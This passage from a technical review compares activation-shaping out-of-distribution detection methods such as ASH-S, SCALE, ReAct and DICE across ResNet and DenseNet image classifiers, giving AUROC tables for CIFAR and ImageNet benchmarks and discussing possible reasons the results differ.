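On SVHN and Textures, ASH-S improves detection with the DenseNet-101 and worsens it with the ResNet-18. The architecture could be the cause, but the networks were also trained differently. For example, the penalty on large weights was five times as strong for OpenOOD's ResNet-18 as for the DenseNet-101. The original tests also pruned 95% of activations, while Kim and colleagues' retest pruned 65%. Training both networks the same way and testing them at the same pruning percentages would show whether the architecture is responsible.

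The tuning results suggest that strong shaping doesn't suit this ResNet-18. Kim and colleagues' search selected the mildest option in its published range for ReAct, VRA, ASH-S and SCALE, which was a percentile of 65 for the last two. At a percentile of zero, ASH-S and SCALE would multiply every input's activations by the same factor, so their scores would rank inputs almost exactly by the largest logit. Scoring by the largest logit gave an AUROC of 89.55% in this test, compared with 85.23% for ASH-S and 86.21% for SCALE. A wider search could therefore have avoided most of the loss, but only by weakening the shaping until it had almost no effect.

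Similarly, DICE improved detection on the DenseNet-101, but Guglielmo and Masana found that it lowered average AUROC on the ResNet-18 from 90.00% to 82.27%. In Kim and colleagues' retest on CIFAR-100, ASH-S lowered the error rate by only 3.5 points, compared with 27 points in the original tests. They suspect that the network learned less useful activations because CIFAR-100 has few training images per class.

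### The same unfamiliar images with fewer familiar classes

Zhang and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet-200 and on the full ImageNet with the same OOD images, so the choice of OOD data can't explain differences between them. These are the AUROCs:

| Training data and network | OOD sets | MSP | Energy | ReAct | DICE | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | near | 83.34% | 82.50% | 81.87% | 81.78% | 82.38% |
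| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | near | 76.02% | 75.89% | 77.38% | 73.07% | 78.17% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | far | 90.13% | 90.86% | 92.31% | 90.80% | 93.90% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | far | 85.23% | 89.47% | 93.67% | 90.95% | 95.74% |

ReAct and ASH improve far-OOD detection on both networks. On the near-OOD sets, they improve detection only for the network trained on the full ImageNet, and plain MSP does best on the other network. The ASH version is probably ASH-B, since the averages nearly match Guglielmo and Masana's results for it.

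Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of both networks trained on altered images, using six different techniques. With standard training and with all six techniques, MSP beat ASH on the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-200, and ASH beat MSP on the same sets for the full ImageNet. The two cases differ in both the number of classes and the size of the network, so either could explain the reversal.

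Kim and colleagues propose a competing method, as do Guglielmo and Masana, so both groups have a reason to look for weaknesses in the older methods. Zhang's team, by contrast, includes Yiyou Sun and Yixuan Li, who helped develop both ReAct and DICE. The team also found that no method consistently outperforms the others, and that ReAct and ASH are much stronger on ImageNet than on the CIFAR datasets.

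### Familiar objects in unusual images

Most of these tests use familiar images that resemble the training images closely. In use, a camera may also produce a blurred or badly lit photograph of a familiar object, which the detector should accept. Zhang and colleagues test this by adding three kinds of image to the ID test data for ImageNet:

- 10,000 images with artificial corruptions, of 15 types and five levels of severity
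- images of familiar classes in other styles
- a newly collected set of ordinary photographs of the ImageNet classes

These additions made detection much harder for all the approaches tested. Shaping methods have particular difficulty because a change in image quality can alter the activations even when the object belongs to a known class. For example, if blur makes a familiar image's activations less evenly spread, SCALE will lower the image's score, just as it would for an unfamiliar object.
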